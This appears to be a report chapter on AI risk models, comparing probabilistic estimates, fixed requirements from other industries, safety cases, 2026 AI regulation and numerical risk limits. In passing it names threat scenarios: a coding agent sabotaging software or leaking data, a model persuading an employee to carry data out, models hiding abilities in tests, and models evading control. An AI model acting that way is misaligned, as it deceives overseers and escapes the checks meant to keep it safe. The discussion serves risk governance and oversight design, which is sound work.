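People use risk models to find weak points, rank risks, compare safeguards, and check a risk against a limit. Only checking against a limit requires the number itself to be right.

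Finding weak points doesn't require probabilities, because the minimal cut sets of a fault tree show any single point of failure. Jackson and colleagues add that building a model exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence before anyone enters a number.

Suppose an assessor estimates that a company's coding agent has a 1 in 20 chance of leaking confidential data this year and a 1 in 5,000 chance of sabotaging the company's software. Either event would cost the company about the same amount, and either estimate could be up to ten times too high or too low. The leak is still the bigger risk, because its lowest plausible probability, 1 in 200, is higher than the highest for sabotage, 1 in 500.

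Now the company compares two safeguards against sabotage, one that stops half of all attempts and one that stops nine in ten. The second is better whether the chance of sabotage is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 500, as long as the agent doesn't change its behaviour in response to the safeguard.

But if the company has promised to keep the chance of sabotage below 1 in 1,000, the same estimate can't show whether it has kept its promise. The best guess is well under the limit, though the true figure could be twice the limit.

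Jackson and colleagues therefore think that checking a limit requires cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates can be enough for setting priorities. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage even though the same safeguard is the most effective in both. However, many current methods probably give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound is a good reason to reject a system if it is above the limit, but it is no reason to accept the system if it is below.

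### Requirements that hold whatever the probability

Touzet and colleagues compared five established industries and concluded that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the event in question is.

| Industry | Probabilistic estimate | Fixed requirement or test |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | How often the core will be damaged, radioactive material will escape and people will be harmed | Emergency cooling must cope with a broken coolant pipe, even if another safety system fails too |
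| Aviation | Likelihood and severity of each hazard | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
| Finance | Size and likelihood of losses | A bank must withstand a severe recession or market crash specified by its regulator |
| Cybersecurity | Expected yearly loss in money | Severity scores for known software flaws, which largely ignore how likely an attack is |
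| US Navy submarines | Occasional estimates for new equipment | The Navy must have evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding |

A plant either meets a fixed requirement or fails it. For the broken pipe, engineers assume pessimistic conditions throughout and calculate whether the fuel stays below a maximum temperature. PRA then covers the combinations of smaller failures that a short list of severe accidents leaves out.

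The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, is the strictest. It certifies a boat only on verifiable facts, such as measurements and test results, which rules out probabilistic risk assessments. Engineers turn to probability mainly when there is no record to rely on, for example to estimate the fire risk from new lithium-ion batteries.

Cybersecurity weakens the claim that every industry has fixed requirements. A severity score helps a company decide which flaw to repair first, but it guarantees nothing. Of the five industries, cybersecurity is also the closest to the hard cases in AI, because its attackers adapt most quickly.

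Fixed requirements still involve some judgment about probability, because somebody has to decide which events are believable enough to include, as with the design basis threat for nuclear plants.

### Why AI systems are hard to certify

Touzet and colleagues want a similar mixture for AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove these harms can't happen. The requirements in other industries are weaker. For example, the take-off rule covers the loss of only one engine. Even so, a proof that an AI system would withstand a specified failure would be useful, though developers can rarely provide one currently.

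Engineers can show that emergency cooling will work because they designed the parts and know the physics of water and heat. Developers don't design the internal logic of a language model. They train the model, then find out by experiment what it does. Experiments can't establish that a model will never do something, because there are too many cases to try. A model that reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-unit prompts.

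A nuclear regulator can also draw up a short list of severe accidents and expect it to stay valid for years. Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for a general-purpose system that people use in countless ways. They point out that a model may get around a safety rule, and that nobody can stage a real loss of control to test the safeguards.

They propose more research, both on AI systems that developers could prove safe and on interpretability, which tries to explain how existing models produce their outputs. They also suspect that guarantees will become necessary at about the time risk models become less reliable, because by then models may routinely hide their abilities in tests.

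Requirements about a system's surroundings are easier to check. An engineer can confirm that a computer has no network connection without understanding the model that runs on it. The lack of a connection would prevent a leak over the internet, though not one in which the model persuades an employee to carry the data out. Somebody still has to check, as the open connection in Anthropic's tests showed.

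### Risk models and safety cases

A safety case is another way to reach a yes-or-no decision. Its writers start with a claim, such as "this agent will not leak our code", and divide it into smaller claims that evidence can support. They also list "defeaters", conditions that would make the argument fail. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

If a company claims that it has found the main routes to a leak and made each one unlikely, a risk model, such as an event tree with probabilities, can supply some of the evidence.

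Touzet and colleagues think a safety case doesn't make the risk model unnecessary, because the people writing a safety case look for the minimum evidence needed to show that a system is safe and don't trace every route to an accident. They may also replace a claim they can't test, such as "this model can't help hackers", with a narrower one they can, such as "this model fails these 40 hacking puzzles". Touzet and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, who warned that a persuasive safety case can hide failures nobody has examined. Writers who want to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them, so Leveson would have them try to show that it is unsafe.

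These are fair criticisms, but Touzet and most of the co-authors work at SaferAI, which built the numerical models of cyberattacks. A risk model can't replace a safety case either. Even if a model puts the chance of a leak at 1 in 500, developers still have to justify the inputs and show that the risk is acceptable. A safety case has to do both, and it can include evidence that doesn't fit naturally into an event tree, such as a mathematical proof or an inspection.

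According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Britain's nuclear regulator relies more on safety cases than on numerical limits. Operators must show that they have reduced each risk until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. The regulator then judges each plant individually, which allows for local differences but makes plants harder to compare.

Some researchers put probabilities on the claims inside a safety case. This shows how confident a company must be in each claim when a conclusion depends on many of them. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the company is 95 percent sure of each, it should be only 60 percent sure that all ten are true. To be 99 percent sure of the conclusion, it would need to be 99.9 percent sure of every claim.

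### What the rules require in late 2026

None of the main rules on advanced AI in the European Union, California or New York obliges a developer to give a numerical probability.

The EU comes closest. Its code of practice is voluntary, but following it is one way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Measure 3.3 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires developers to model each large-scale risk with methods that are at least state of the art. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. However, the estimate may be purely qualitative, and one of the code's own examples is "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

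Developers also choose their own standard of acceptable risk. Measure 4.1 requires them to define measurable risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and to leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments. Under Measure 4.2, they may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable by their own criteria.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). They must also send the state a summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act copies much of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

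The New York law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the kinds of incident that count: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and a model evading control. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the law specifies the scenario and the consequence, but uses the word "material" instead of a probability.

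New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and breaking the developer's own framework counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to avoid putting numbers in their frameworks. A company that promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 might have to defend its arithmetic in court. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to keep the risk "low".

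Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' common template as effectively a national standard, but it is a standard for disclosure. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that nothing sets a substantive safety standard that a model must meet before release.

That could change in California, which published recommendations in November 2026 (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these proposals, the state would set minimum safety standards itself, require independent testing, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The proposals are not yet law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues instead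 for starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The case for a numerical limit

Nuclear regulators use numerical thresholds for accident frequency. Behrens and Özcan report that the NRC wants core damage to occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large radioactive release less than once in a million. France's limit for core damage is once in 100,000 reactor-years. The NRC's 1975 estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years would be within the American threshold but five times the French limit.

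*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) calls for something similar for AI where the evidence allows it. Setting a limit forces people to decide how much risk they will accept before they know which product the limit will affect. It also lets outsiders compare companies. Jackson and colleagues note that developers' current phrases, such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently.

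The proposal expresses the limit as an X percent chance of Y harm but doesn't set the values. Caputo and colleagues give an example in which a 1 percent chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5 percent chance isn't, but only as an illustration. They regard the actual level as a political question, which governments have so far left to the companies. Touzet and colleagues also leave the level to policymakers.

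The NRC's limit for large releases, one in a million a year, can illustrate what a strict limit on AI risk would mean. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent by 2070 averages about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly 1,000 times that limit. The 2026 bow-tie estimate of 12.8 percent averages about 1 in 300 a year, roughly 3,000 times the limit. Either estimate could be 100 times too high and still exceed the limit.

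However, those estimates cover every developer over several decades, while a regulator has to decide about one model now. Most of the risk may come from systems that nobody has built yet. Risk also adds up across companies. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter expected these duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each stay just below a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the public faces a total risk of about 1 in 670 a year.

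A single limit on the chance of a disaster can also hide how large the disaster would be. A bank might calculate that it will lose no more than $1 million on 95 percent of days, but this doesn't show whether it would lose $2 million or $2 billion on one of the others. Banks therefore also estimate the average loss on the worst 5 percent of days. A limit on the chance of killing more than 50 people would treat 51 deaths and 5 million deaths as the same event. Regulators could avoid this by setting stricter limits for larger harms, as the NRC does for large releases.

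### The case against

The main objection is that the estimates aren't good enough. Caputo and colleagues accept this for some risks, where the error bars would be unacceptably large. They think numbers suit cybersecurity best, because attacks are frequent and people report many of them. For loss of control, even the severity is hard to estimate, so they would describe a set of scenarios instead. Comparing such uncertain estimates with a limit also risks the false precision that Jackson and colleagues warn about.

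A limit also gives developers a reason to adjust their guesses. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and a scenario has five steps. If the assessors give each step a probability of 0.30, the product is about 1 in 410 and the model fails. If they give each step 0.25, the product is about 1 in 1,020 and it passes. No reviewer could prove that 0.25 was wrong for any step, and the assessors could arrive at it without dishonesty by resolving each doubt in their employer's favour.

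The same pressure applies to the list of scenarios, since a limit would penalise a company for searching thoroughly.

Nuclear operators face these temptations too, but their regulators can check many of the inputs against operating records. For AI, Jackson and colleagues recommend separating the roles. Developers would produce a basic risk model, outside evaluators with their own information would challenge it, and no organisation would audit a model it had helped to build. A regulator could also fix the structure of the calculation before the developer has seen any test results. That would leave less room for adjustment, but the model would have to be simpler and couldn't easily include a hazard discovered later.
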